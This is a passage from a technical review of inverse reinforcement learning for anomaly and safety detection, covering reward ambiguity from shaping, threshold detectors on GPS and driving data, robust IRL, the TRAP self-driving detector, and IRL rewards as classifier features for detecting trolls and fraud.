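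Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an application tolerates the ambiguity if every reward that fits the data leads to the same output. Training a policy in the original environment passes this test. Skalse and Abate show that if the expert follows the maximum entropy model, every reward that fits the data ranks all possible policies exactly as the true reward does. Applying a threshold to the reward of single steps fails the test, as the table shows.

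Scoring complete trips is safer than scoring individual steps. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) distinguish identifying the total reward of each trajectory from identifying the reward of each step. They prove that a maximum entropy expert's behaviour determines the totals, up to a constant, if all trajectories begin in the same state and each action has only one possible outcome. This is why the totals in the table agree, so a ranking of complete trips could not separate the four rewards either. But a detector that waits for the total cannot prevent unsafe behaviour on that trip.

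When outcomes are random, even the totals can be uncertain. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which the next state is equally likely to be any state, whatever the agent does. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the others, the expert acts at random, just as it would if all states were equal. Similarly, the experts' choices cannot reveal a hazard that strikes whatever they do. Nor do the demonstrations constrain the reward in places the experts could not reach, such as an aisle behind a locked door, so a monitored robot that got through the door would receive a score based on no evidence. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result that the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on steps that have no chance of occurring under the expert's policy.

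### The soft advantage

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state, $Q(s,a)$, and the value of the state itself, $V(s)$, by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ at each step is therefore the same for all four rewards. Under the maximum entropy model, this difference is the soft advantage, $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$.

For the robot, the entry reward gives choosing X a value of $-2.94 + 0$, and the exit reward gives it $0 - 2.94$. Choosing A is worth 0 in both cases. The value of S under this model is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the action values:

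$$V(S) = \ln\big(e^{0} + e^{-2.94}\big) = 0.05$$

The soft advantage of choosing X is therefore $-2.94 - 0.05 \approx -3.00$ (calculated from unrounded values), which is $\ln 0.05$. Leaving X is the robot's only option there, so its soft advantage is $\ln 1 = 0$. A threshold of −2 on the soft advantage would raise the alarm at S under all four rewards. This is a good reason to use action values instead of rewards, as some detectors do.

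However, behaviour cloning can supply the soft advantage without IRL. The soft advantage also measures only the agent's choice in its current state. If somebody pushed the robot into X, driving on would get a soft advantage of 0 and the detector would not flag it, even though the floor would be just as wet.

An engineer who already has a recovered reward can also remove the shaping from it. Skalse and Abate's method takes any fixed policy $\pi$, computes its values under the recovered reward, and replaces each reward with

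$$r(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

With the experts' own policy as $\pi$, all four rewards in the table become 0.15 for entering A, −2.80 for entering X and 0 for leaving either aisle. The converted rewards average zero in every state under $\pi$. Rawat and Rust report that if the true reward has this property for some known policy, the demonstrations identify that reward exactly. But the demonstrations cannot show whether the true reward has this property. The conversion is useful because it makes the alarm consistent between two runs of the same IRL method, but it does not reveal what the experts cared about.

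### How often and how bad

Even when it is settled where the alarm goes off, the size of the recovered reward reflects how often the experts avoided something, which may have little to do with how harmful it is. A noisy aisle, or one with a live electric cable across it, would get the same −2.94 as a slippery aisle if the experts took it on 5 per cent of trips.

People usually avoid live cables more reliably than noise, and to that extent the reward carries information about severity. But this requires the experts to know about the cable, and they also weigh the danger against whatever X offers. If X is a shortcut, a danger worth −5 and a time saving worth 2.06 add up to −2.94, the same as a slightly unpleasant aisle with no advantages. Similarly, a rational expert treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident valued at −2,940 the same as a certain nuisance valued at −2.94.

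The worst hazards are the hardest to tell apart because experts hardly ever approach them. Experts who would enter X once in 1,000 trips imply an entry reward of −6.9, and experts who would enter it once in a million trips imply −13.8. Over 100 recorded trips, the first group would have about a 90 per cent chance of never entering X and the second would almost certainly never enter it, so a record with no visits does little to distinguish between them.

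The scale of the reward also depends on an assumption about how randomly the experts choose. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, notes that multiplying all rewards by a constant can leave the predictions unchanged if the assumed randomness changes to match. If the experts choose ten times as erratically as the model assumes, the true penalty for X is −29.4. This error only rescales the reward, according to Skalse and Abate, whereas other errors in the model of the expert can distort it much more. Standardising removes the scale only if the experts are equally careful everywhere. If they are more careful around people than around shelves, no single correction will put both kinds of penalty on the same scale.

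In the robot example, standardising removes the size of the penalty. The entry reward takes only two values, so the standardised score of the lower one depends only on the share of steps that have it, here 5 in 200. Entering X would score −6.24 whether the penalty was 3 or 3,000.

### Narrowing the ambiguity

Rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well in one environment can lead to different predictions in another. Suppose a second warehouse has a conveyor at the entrance to X that takes half of the entering robots straight to G. Under the entry reward, every entry still carries a penalty of 2.94, so the experts would still choose X on 5 per cent of trips. Under the exit reward, only half of the robots have to drive out of X, so the expected penalty is 1.47 and the experts would choose X on 19 per cent of trips. A hundred trips in this warehouse should be enough to tell the two rewards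 apart.

Cao and colleagues prove that expert demonstrations in two environments can determine every step's reward up to a single constant. The experts must act on the same reward in both, and the environments' transitions or discount factors must differ enough that no change to the reward counts as shaping in both, except in trivial cases. The two warehouses do not fully meet this condition. They determine the reward for leaving X, but they do not separate the reward for entering A from the reward for leaving it. Environments that barely differ may meet the condition, but small errors in the estimated probabilities would then cause large errors in the reward.

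If researchers can choose the environments freely, they do not need many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a method for recovering a reward over $d$ states to within an error $\epsilon$, using a number of environments that grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. This seems practical in a simulator, but few companies would rebuild a warehouse several times to calibrate a detector of unsafe behaviour.

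The same sensitivity to the environment is a risk when the demonstrations come from only one environment. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some rewards that fitted the old environment equally well conflict completely in the new one. The same holds for a change in the discount factor whenever actions affect what happens next. This weakens one of the main arguments for using IRL in a monitor, which was that a reward still applies when conditions change, because the recovered reward may not still apply even though the true reward does.

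A known deadline can also help identify the reward. If every trajectory stops after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is, the leftover term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ differs between trajectories, so shaping can affect behaviour. Near the deadline, the expert has little future to consider, so its choices reflect the immediate rewards more directly. Kim and colleagues study environments in which each action has one outcome and the agent can get from any step to any other. They show that, with a long enough deadline, the behaviour of a maximum entropy expert determines every step's reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same over time and the lengths of all possible loops share no common factor greater than 1. A single place where the agent can stand still guarantees the loop condition, because standing still is a loop of length 1. The result does not apply to the delivery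 robot, because its trips end on arrival at G and it never loops.

The remaining option is to assume that the reward depends on the state alone, as Fu and colleagues did in adversarial IRL. Cao and colleagues tightened the conditions under which this works. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. If each action has one outcome, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. With random outcomes, the agent also needs enough actions to influence which of the possible next states it reaches. Sometimes no state-only reward fits the expert's policy, which shows that the assumption is wrong.

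In the robot's case, aisles A and X are linked through S, so the assumption determines that being in X is 2.94 worse than being in A. But the steps into A and X must now have the same reward, because both start at S. The whole penalty falls on the step out of X, as in the exit reward, so the alarm comes when the robot is already on the wet floor. To get the warning earlier, an engineer would have to score each step by the reward of the state it leads to.

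## Flagging steps whose recovered reward is low

The simplest way to use a recovered reward is to raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold. The engineer has to choose that threshold even though the reward has no natural units, and has to decide whether to judge single steps or whole trips. Oh and Iyengar standardised the reward, used it to score both steps and trips, and tested the method on GPS records of private individuals and taxi drivers.

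### The normality score

Oh and Iyengar compute the normality score $n(s,a)$ of each step, taking the average and the standard deviation of the rewards over all observations. A score of 0 means an ordinary reward, and only negative scores are suspicious. The score of a trajectory is the average over its steps:

$$N(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} n(s,a)$$

Oh and Iyengar flag a step or a trajectory as an anomaly if its score is below −2, a threshold they chose after looking at the scores of sample trips. In one of these trips, the score dropped during an unusual detour and rose again on the way back, so the detector could show where the anomaly began and ended.

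Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts the score to how regular a person's habits are. Suppose the reward of a step is 3 below average. If the person takes the same few routes every day and the standard deviation is 1, the step scores −3 and sets off the alarm. If the person's trips vary more and the standard deviation is 2, it scores −1.5 and does not. This makes sense for detecting a change of habits, but it is awkward for safety, because a step's reward must fall further below average to set off the alarm for an erratic driver, whose rewards vary widely, than for a steady one.

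### Tests on GPS records

GeoLife is a public collection of more than 17,000 GPS trajectories recorded by 182 people over three years. Oh and Iyengar picked the ten people with the most trajectories and learned a separate reward for each. They also used more than a million trips by 442 taxi drivers in Porto, and learned one shared reward for all the drivers.

The anomalies in both collections are unlabelled, so Oh and Iyengar had to define them. In GeoLife, they inserted other people's trips into each person's record and hand-labelled some of the person's own trips, such as the one with the detour. In Porto, they counted every taxi trip longer than 50 minutes as an anomaly, and cut off the ends of these trips so that no detector could recognise them by their length.

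None of these anomalies is dangerous in itself. Somebody else's journey to work or a long taxi ride across town may be safe. The reward network's inputs leave out other cars and pedestrians, so it could not detect a near-collision unless the traveller's own movement changed. Oh and Iyengar knew of a public data set with labels for aggressive and drowsy driving, but did not use it because it covered only six drivers. That is too few to learn from, though it might have been enough for a small test of whether low scores are related to danger.

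They compared the detector with four others. Local outlier factor checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data. The other two are autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct normal data and tend to reconstruct unfamiliar data badly. One of them is an LSTM, which processes the points in order. Each cell of the table gives recall, precision and F1.

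| Detector | GeoLife, 5% anomalies | GeoLife, 10% anomalies | Porto taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.620 / 0.083 / 0.146 | 0.610 / 0.154 / 0.245 | 0.483 / 0.478 / 0.481 |
| One-class SVM | 0.570 / 0.079 / 0.139 | 0.620 / 0.168 / 0.263 | 0.491 / 0.474 / 0.482 |
| Feed-forward autoencoder | 0.650 / 0.099 / 0.171 | 0.660 / 0.173 / 0.274 | 0.521 / 0.873 / 0.652 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.690 / 0.112 / 0.192 | 0.720 / 0.199 / 0.312 | 0.555 / 0.871 / 0.678 |
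| Recovered reward | 0.810 / 0.158 / 0.264 | 0.850 / 0.314 / 0.458 | 0.566 / 0.924 / 0.702 |

The recovered reward gave the best result in every column, with a large lead on GeoLife. A variant that also required the reward network to be confident did a little better on GeoLife and a little worse on the taxis. However, the comparison somewhat favours the recovered reward, because local outlier factor and the one-class SVM ran on a software library's default settings, while Oh and Iyengar chose their own threshold after seeing sample GeoLife trips, including an inserted one. They also did not compare their detector with a cloned policy, which can supply a valid maximum entropy reward without IRL. The experiment therefore shows that modelling behaviour step by step helps, but does not show that IRL is the reason.

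Even the best detector raised many false alarms. The results for individual people in the 10 per cent test are consistent with each person having 100 test trips, ten of them anomalous. If so, the detector caught 85 of the 100 anomalous trips across all ten people and flagged about 190 of the 900 normal ones, or 21 per cent. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 2 per cent would fall below the threshold of −2, so the threshold is much less strict in practice than it appears.

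The false alarm rate was about the same in the 5 per cent test, at 23 per cent, but precision was only half as high because there were fewer anomalies. If one trip in 100 were anomalous, only about 4 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The higher precision on the taxi data, 0.924, isn't comparable with the GeoLife figures because it depends on what share of the test trips were long. The detector also missed more than two fifths of the long trips.

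### Single steps and whole trips

Another person's trip tends to score low from start to finish, so averaging over the trip works well. Dangerous behaviour is often much shorter. Suppose that 49 steps of a 50-step trajectory score +0.1 and one step scores −4. The average is

$$\frac{49 \times 0.1 - 4}{50} = \frac{0.9}{50} = 0.018$$

The single step is far below the threshold of −2, but the trajectory as a whole looks slightly better than normal. It would take 26 steps at −4 to bring the average below −2. Most GeoLife devices recorded a point every one to five seconds or every five to ten metres, and some trips have more than 3,000 points, so a few seconds of dangerous driving would hardly affect the average.

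Even a two-step window misses the step that scored −4, because averaging it with one neighbouring step gives −1.95, which is still above the threshold. Raising the alarm at any single step below −2 would catch it, but false alarms would then be more likely on longer trips. If 1 per cent of ordinary steps score below −2, independently of each other, a normal trip of 50 steps has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a normal trip of 500 steps is almost certain to have one.

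Averaging over a whole trip gives some protection against potential shaping. The delivery robot's trip through the wet aisle X has an average score of −3.04 under both the entry reward and the exit reward, and −4.36 under the split reward. All three are below −2, so the detector would flag the trip wherever the penalty falls, but only after the trip was over. Under the shifted reward, the detector still misses the trip at a fixed threshold of −2. The rewards of −3 and 3 on every ordinary trip raise the standard deviation to 2.96, and the trip through X then scores only −0.47, though it still ranks below the trips through A.

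Later detectors score segments longer than a step but shorter than a trip. In *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, Wang, Alpcan and colleagues (2025) divide a long journey into subgoals, such as a ship's waypoints. They learn from normal journeys how valuable each choice of next subgoal is, and flag choices whose value is too low. This can catch a ship that switches from one normal route to another, even if it sails each leg in the usual way. A separate model checks the path between subgoals. Wang and colleagues report F1 scores about 18 per cent higher on average than those of the best existing methods, but their anomalies, too, are departures from usual routes.

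### Anomalies among the demonstrations

All of these scores rely on the demonstrations showing normal behaviour. Real records usually contain some behaviour that a detector should flag, and maximum entropy IRL raises the reward of whatever the records contain. Suppose a careless operator adds 20 trips through X to the robot's 100 recorded trips. The share of trips through X rises from 5 in 100 to 25 in 120, and the penalty for entering X shrinks from −2.94 to $\ln(25/95) = -1.34$. Under the entry reward, the average score of a trip through X rises from −3.04 to −1.30, which is above the threshold, so the detector no longer flags it.

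Oh and Iyengar accept that the training data may contain a small share of anomalies and argue that their Bayesian form of IRL can cope with them. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, had already built a method specifically for this problem. It gives each demonstrated action its own reliability $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, and assumes that the demonstrator chose the action with probability

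$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a'))}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value. At $\alpha = 0$, the demonstrator picks at random. If entering A has a value of 0 and entering X a value of −2.94, a demonstrator with a reliability of 1 enters X on 5 per cent of trips, and one with a reliability of 0.1 does so on 43 per cent. A trip through X is therefore evidence of low reliability.

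The method alternates between estimating how reliable each demonstration is under the current reward and refitting the reward with little weight on the unreliable ones, until the results settle. Without a further assumption, it could classify any behaviour as unreliable. Zheng and colleagues therefore write the reliability as $\alpha = \exp(-u^2)$ and assume that $u$ follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak keeps the reliability of most demonstrations close to 1, while the tails allow a few to fall close to 0. A bell curve's thinner tails would leave the worst demonstrations with too much influence on the reward.

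Zheng and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, simple simulated mazes in which they knew the true reward. They made 10 per cent of the trajectories anomalous by giving them an average reliability of 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the rest. Their method recovered the reward more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL or a version with a bell curve, and was better at identifying the anomalous trajectories. The test favoured their method because the anomalies came from the same formula the method uses to explain them.

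They also used more than 3,000 taxi trajectories from Shenzhen, on a network of about 500 road segments. Most were trips with passengers, but 10 per cent of the training data were trips without passengers or obvious detours. The method again separated the unoccupied trips from the others better than the two methods it was compared with. But a driver without a passenger is looking for one, which is a different purpose from carrying one but isn't dangerous.

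*Outlier-robust inverse reinforcement learning and reward-based detection of anomalous driving behaviors* (Li, Shehab and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to driving. According to Bastola and colleagues, the method learns a common reward that captures how the majority drive and identifies the outliers at the same time. The detector still needs a threshold tuned for each application.

Robust methods of this kind rely on bad demonstrations being rare. If nine forklift drivers in ten reverse without looking, the common reward will favour doing so, and the method may treat the one careful driver as unreliable. It would then give that driver's trips less weight, and the reward would contain even less information about the danger.

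### A reversed result

Bastola and colleagues later re-implemented Oh and Iyengar's detector and tested it on more than 14,000 simulated car trajectories. Their anomalies are closer to dangerous behaviour than those in the GPS tests. Fixed rules label a trajectory as anomalous if it contains zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, frequent lane changes, driving between two lanes, or tailgating. But some of the rules are strict. The limit for turns, a sideways acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, comes from research on passenger comfort.

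The detector had a precision of 0.318, a recall of 0.579 and an F1 of 0.411. Its accuracy was 0.269 and its Matthews correlation coefficient was −0.491, far below the 0 expected from guessing. Together, these figures imply roughly the following results per 1,000 trajectories:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 255 | 185 | 440 |
| Normal | 546 | 14 | 560 |

The detector flagged about 97 per cent of the normal trajectories but only 58 per cent of the anomalous ones. Reversing every prediction would raise the accuracy to 0.731 and the correlation to +0.491, compared with 0.185 for a one-class SVM in the same test. The score was therefore informative but had the wrong sign. Among the 20 per cent of trajectories that the detector rated most normal, about 93 per cent were anomalous.

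A badly chosen threshold cannot be the whole explanation. If the scores had ranked normal trajectories above anomalous ones, the detector would have flagged a larger share of the anomalous trajectories than of the normal ones at any threshold. The threshold also seems to have been wrong. Bastola and colleagues report searching for the one with the highest F1, but flagging every trajectory would have given an F1 of 0.611. Either the search did not cover a wide enough range or it used different data from the final test.

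One possible cause is a programming mistake. The detector uses guided cost learning, which works with costs, so code that treats a cost as a reward would reverse every score. Another possible cause is the policy that supplies the comparison trajectories during training. If the vehicle barely moves or soon crashes under that policy, the learned reward may simply favour fast, continuous driving, and some reckless trajectories would then score better than cautious ones.

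The expert trajectories also contained anomalies. If these were as common there as in the test data (44 per cent), they were too frequent for a Bayesian method to be expected to tolerate. Contamination alone would normally raise the reward for anomalous driving to the level of normal driving, but not above it. But tailgating in dense traffic may look much the same every time, while normal driving varies with the road, so the most repetitive behaviour could have received the highest reward.

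The reversal may not apply to every kind of anomaly. Bastola and colleagues found that the detector did well on sudden braking but failed on nearly everything else. Braking may have received low rewards while other anomalies received high ones. If so, changing the sign would fix some errors and create others. But the success with braking is only weak evidence that braking received low rewards, because the detector flagged 80 per cent of all trajectories.

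Bastola and colleagues ran this test while presenting a competing detector, which scored an F1 of 0.822 on the same trajectories, and researchers have less reason to look for mistakes in a rival method than in their own. A correlation so far below zero suggests that something specific went wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how well a careful implementation would work on driving data. It does show why a detector needs a test on labelled examples before anyone relies on it. In a sample of 100 labelled trajectories, this one would have flagged about 55 of the 56 normal ones and only about 25 of the 44 anomalous ones, which would have been enough to reveal the reversal.

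## Giving the reward to a classifier as an input

A detector that thresholds the reward fails if dangerous behaviour receives high rewards. A classifier trained on labelled examples can avoid this, because it learns from the labels whether a high reward indicates safe or dangerous behaviour. The recovered reward is then a *reward feature*, one input among several. Bastola and colleagues took this approach in TRAP (Trajectory-Reward Guided Adaptive Pretraining), their detector for self-driving cars. TRAP did far better in their tests than Oh and Iyengar's threshold detector, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

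### How TRAP works

TRAP learns its reward from driving trajectories ranked by their noise, much as D-REX does. At each step, the reward network maps the observation $o_t$ to a single number, $r_t = \hat r(o_t)$. The observation consists of 264 sensor readings, 240 of which are laser distances.

The classifier also needs labels. Anomalies can take endless forms, so Bastola and colleagues label the outcome instead. A trajectory gets the label 1 if the simulation ends because the car hits something or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise. They call such an ending the *worst-case terminus*. The simulator supplies these labels automatically. To get enough crashes, they varied the traffic density and added noise to the expert policy.

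A small network $\Psi$ then combines the observation, the action and the reward of each step into a single vector:

$$h_t = \Psi(o_t, a_t, r_t)$$

These vectors go to DistilBERT, a compact language model that normally reads text. Each step takes the place of a word, and the trajectory takes the place of a sentence. Bastola and colleagues fine-tune DistilBERT to predict the crash label from the sequence. TRAP still needs a threshold above which its output sets off the alarm, although they criticise earlier detectors for depending on one.

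### Training on early fragments

Predicting the label from a complete trajectory would be trivial, because the last few laser readings show the collision. To get an earlier warning, TRAP cuts the training trajectories short at random points. It then adds several copies of each crash trajectory, each cut to the first $k$ steps, where $k$ is random and can be as low as 2. All the copies keep the label 1. If a car crashes at step 200 and the classifier is given only the first 40 steps, it has to rely on earlier signs, such as drifting or following too closely.

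The idea is sound, because if 3 in 10 trajectories with a certain opening end in a crash, the best output for that opening is 0.3, a useful estimate of the risk at that moment. But this works only if the training data contain crash-bound and safe openings in the right proportions, and TRAP adds fragments only of trajectories that end in a crash. If 200 of 1,000 training trajectories end in a crash and TRAP makes ten fragments of each, the training set has 2,200 crash examples and 800 safe ones, so the share of crashes rises from 20 to 73 per cent.

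Nearly all the very short examples would also come from crashes. The classifier could do well in training by classifying short trajectories as dangerous. In a real car, it would then raise the alarm at the start of every trip, when it has seen only a few steps. Bastola and colleagues do not test for this. Cutting up the safe trajectories in the same way would remove the shortcut.

They also give a mathematical account of why the fragments should lead to early detection. One of its formulas is

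$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}} \cdot \exp\Big(-\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{k} \hat r(o_t)\Big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of DistilBERT. According to Bastola and colleagues, this imposes a steep penalty when a trajectory with a high reward ends in a crash or one with a low reward avoids a crash. The formula as printed does neither. With $\alpha = 1$, a crash trajectory with a total reward of 2 adds 0.14 to the penalty and one with a total of −2 adds 7.39, so the penalty falls as the reward rises. Trajectories without a crash add nothing. The classifier's parameters do not appear inside the brackets at all, so no change to the classifier could reduce the penalty.

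TRAP finishes learning the reward before it makes the random cuts, so the cuts can't force the reward function to emphasise early warning signs, as Bastola and colleagues claim they do. In practice, TRAP trains the classifier with the standard loss for predicting labels. The faulty formula therefore doesn't invalidate the experiment, but the formula provides no evidence of early warning.

That evidence would require measuring how long before a crash the alarm goes off, which Bastola and colleagues do not report. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which predicts when AI agents will commit safety violations, reports that its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, with a median of 4. That average covers only the violations it detected, so it is meaningful only alongside recall.

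### The driving experiment

Bastola and colleagues trained TRAP on 5,000 trajectories from the MetaDrive driving simulator, each with its own randomly generated road and traffic. They tested it on more than 14,000 trajectories, the same ones used to test Oh and Iyengar's detector. The rules that label the test trajectories use the car's heading, speed and acceleration from the simulator, while TRAP has to rely on the car's sensors. Before scoring, Bastola and colleagues cut off the final steps of each trajectory so that TRAP could not see the crash itself.

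The table compares TRAP with three detectors trained without labels, three trained on the crash labels, and the reimplementation of Oh and Iyengar's method. The isolation forest splits the data at random and treats points that are quickly separated from the rest as anomalous. The supervised autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input and predict the label at the same time.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC | AUC |
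|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.503 | 0.777 | 0.611 | 0.185 | – |
| Isolation forest | 0.949 | 0.539 | 0.688 | 0.592 | – |
| Local outlier factor | 0.724 | 0.379 | 0.498 | 0.313 | – |
| LSTM (crash labels) | 0.925 | 0.508 | 0.656 | 0.552 | 0.766 |
| Decision tree (crash labels) | 0.838 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.51 |
| Supervised autoencoder (crash labels) | 0.878 | 0.234 | 0.370 | 0.322 | 0.604 |
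| Oh and Iyengar | 0.318 | 0.579 | 0.411 | −0.491 | – |
| TRAP | 0.754 | 0.902 | 0.822 | 0.667 | 0.90 |

TRAP has the best score in every column except precision. Its recall is 39 percentage points higher than the LSTM's, but its precision is 17 points lower, so part of the difference in recall comes from a more sensitive threshold. TRAP's AUC is also higher, at 0.90 versus 0.766, which means it ranks these trajectories better.

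However, TRAP was trained on labels that mark crashes but tested on labels that mark broken rules. Bastola and colleagues write that anomalies which lead to no hazard are of little interest, yet their test counts a brisk but safe turn as an anomaly. They do not report TRAP's recall for crashes, which could be higher or lower than 0.902.

### Noisy sensors and missing anomaly types

Bastola and colleagues repeated the test with eight kinds of noise in the laser readings, each at three strengths. The noise imitates rain, fog, dust and failing sensors. TRAP's F1 stayed between 0.803 and 0.877 in all 24 settings, and its MCC between 0.630 and 0.782.

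The isolation forest was less consistent. Its MCC fell to 0.101 with strong noise of the kind that fog and sunlight cause, and to 0.042 with a strong mixture of several kinds of noise. The corresponding F1 scores, 0.617 and 0.612, hardly show this failure, because flagging every trajectory in this test gives 0.611. In the other settings it was competitive, with a higher MCC than TRAP in 10 of the 24, even though it used no labels or rewards.

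Noise sometimes improved the results. When Bastola and colleagues set many laser readings to zero at random, TRAP's F1 rose from 0.822 to as much as 0.877. They suggest that noise can increase the contrast between normal and anomalous trajectories. Another possibility is that TRAP relies mostly on the car's actions and the lane sensors, which the noise didn't affect. If so, the reward may not matter much either, because it depends heavily on the lasers.

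In another set of tests, they removed some types of anomaly from the training trajectories to see whether TRAP would still recognise them. The table gives the F1 scores with two or three of the five groups removed.

| Groups removed from training | TRAP | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most common | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.727 |
| Three most common | 0.871 | 0.849 | 0.725 |
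| Two rarest | 0.732 | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Three rarest | 0.820 | 0.801 | 0.723 |

TRAP performed well without the common types, which is encouraging because it may also detect anomalies nobody has thought of. Oddly, removing the two rarest groups lowered its F1 by 0.09, while removing the three rarest made almost no difference. One explanation is that results vary a lot between training runs. Bastola and colleagues give only one figure for each setting, so it is hard to tell, and small leads in this table should not count for much.

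### What a derived input can add

TRAP calculates the reward from the observation, and the classifier already receives the observation. If $y$ is the crash label, then

$$P(y \mid o, a, \hat r(o)) = P(y \mid o, a)$$

The reward $\hat r(o)$ is computed from $o$ alone, so adding it to the classifier's input provides no new information about a step or a sequence of steps. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the classifier would do just as well without the reward.

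Real classifiers are trained on limited data, and a derived input can make learning easier. Suppose a car is 15 metres behind another. At 10 metres per second the time gap is 1.5 seconds, but at 30 metres per second it is only half a second. A classifier given the distance and speed has to learn from examples that their ratio matters, while one given the time gap needs only a threshold. A good reward could simplify the task in a similar way by reducing 264 sensor readings to one number.

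The reward can also give the classifier information from other data. TRAP's reward network learned from ranked trajectories, and the ranking may contain information that the crash labels do not. A reward from such a network adds no new data about the current step, but it may help the classifier interpret that step.

TRAP probably gains little from this. The ranking reflects how much noise Bastola and colleagues added to the expert policy, and they produced some of the crashes by adding noise too. Both the reward and the crash labels therefore train the classifier to distinguish noisy driving from clean driving. Bastola and colleagues describe the test trajectories as differing from the training ones mainly in random seed, so the test set probably contains noisy driving as well. Random steering would often break the rules against zigzagging and sharp turns. TRAP's score may therefore partly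 measure how well it recognises artificial noise, which may not resemble a real fault such as a badly calibrated brake.

A derived input should help most when training data is scarce, and TRAP also does not seem to be short of data. Bastola and colleagues found that training on more than 5,000 trajectories brought no significant improvement.

Training the same DistilBERT on the same fragments without the reward would show whether the reward helps, but Bastola and colleagues do not report doing this. The closest comparison is with the LSTM, which also learned from crash labels. However, the LSTM is a different network, and they do not say whether it was trained on the fragments. TRAP's lead over the LSTM could therefore come from DistilBERT, the fragments, the reward or some combination of them.

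*SafetyDrift* shows why such a run is worth doing, since more inputs do not always make a better predictor. Its model describes an AI agent's situation along several dimensions, and removing the one for data exposure raised the accuracy of predicting the next state by 7 points, to 80.9 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from having fewer states to tell apart.

### Evidence from trolls and simulated agents

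In *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020) come closest to testing a classifier with and without the reward. They studied 342 Twitter accounts that the US Congress had identified as Russian trolls, along with 1,981 ordinary accounts. They treated the feedback an account receives as the state and what it does next, such as posting or replying, as the action, which gives 12 combinations of state and action. They fitted a separate maximum entropy reward to each account and passed its 12 values to a classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.891.

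In *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM directly on sequences of states and actions, without using a reward. They then scored each account by the share of its sequences that the LSTM classified as a troll's. On a data set with equal numbers of trolls and ordinary accounts, their method had an F1 of 0.897, compared with 0.845 for the method based on rewards. The AUCs were closer, at 0.905 and 0.891.

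This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two methods also use different classifiers and the LSTM sees the order of events. But the result is what we would expect if a derived input adds little when data are plentiful, and the LSTM had more than 41,000 sequences of 200 steps to learn from. Feedback from other users, which was new information, made a much larger difference. When Ezzeddine and colleagues gave the LSTM only the actions, its AUC for classifying single sequences was about 0.82, compared with about 0.99 when they included the feedback.

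Qiao and Beling (2013) found in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* that rewards can help a great deal when data are scarce. They simulated 400 agents with two kinds of goals on a grid of 100 squares and recorded trajectories of only six steps each. An algorithm then sorted the agents into groups, using either their recovered rewards or simple summaries of their behaviour. They scored the groups from 0 (unrelated to the goals) to 1 (a perfect match). With 16 trajectories per agent, the rewards scored 0.78 and the summaries less than 0.02. With 200, the rewards scored 0.81 and the better summary 0.16.

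In the other experiment, the agents interviewed job applicants one at a time and followed one of three rules for when to stop and hire. The task was to tell apart agents who used different settings of the same rule. For one rule, the rewards scored 0.55 and the raw behaviour 0.06 after one trajectory. After 91 trajectories, the scores were 1.00 and 0.97. For another rule, the raw behaviour had slightly overtaken the rewards by then.

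These results favour the reward partly because IRL used a model of how each environment responds to actions, which the simple summaries did not use. The quality of the reward also mattered, since an older IRL algorithm scored no better than the raw summaries on the grid. Qiao and Beling did not compare the rewards with a modern sequence network like the one that outperformed IRL rewards on Twitter.

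A reward feature therefore seems most promising when examples are few and the engineer has a good model of the environment. A driving simulator may provide a good model, but examples are not scarce there, because it can produce as many labelled crashes as anyone wants. TRAP's reward also uses nothing from a model of the environment except the simulated trajectories.

Other recent detectors don't use a reward feature. *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) aims to detect unusual decisions by ships and presents imitation learning from logged trajectories as a practical alternative that needs no reward. It focuses on giving the detector context and on how rare that context is.

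*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a reward from recorded fraud, trains a policy on that reward, and uses the policy to generate synthetic fraudulent payments for training the detector. This addresses the shortage of labelled anomalies, although the synthetic fraud is likely to resemble the fraud already on record.

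The same method also compares the reward of each action with the average for the available alternatives:

$$\Delta r_t = r(s_t, a_t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a} r(s_t, a)$$

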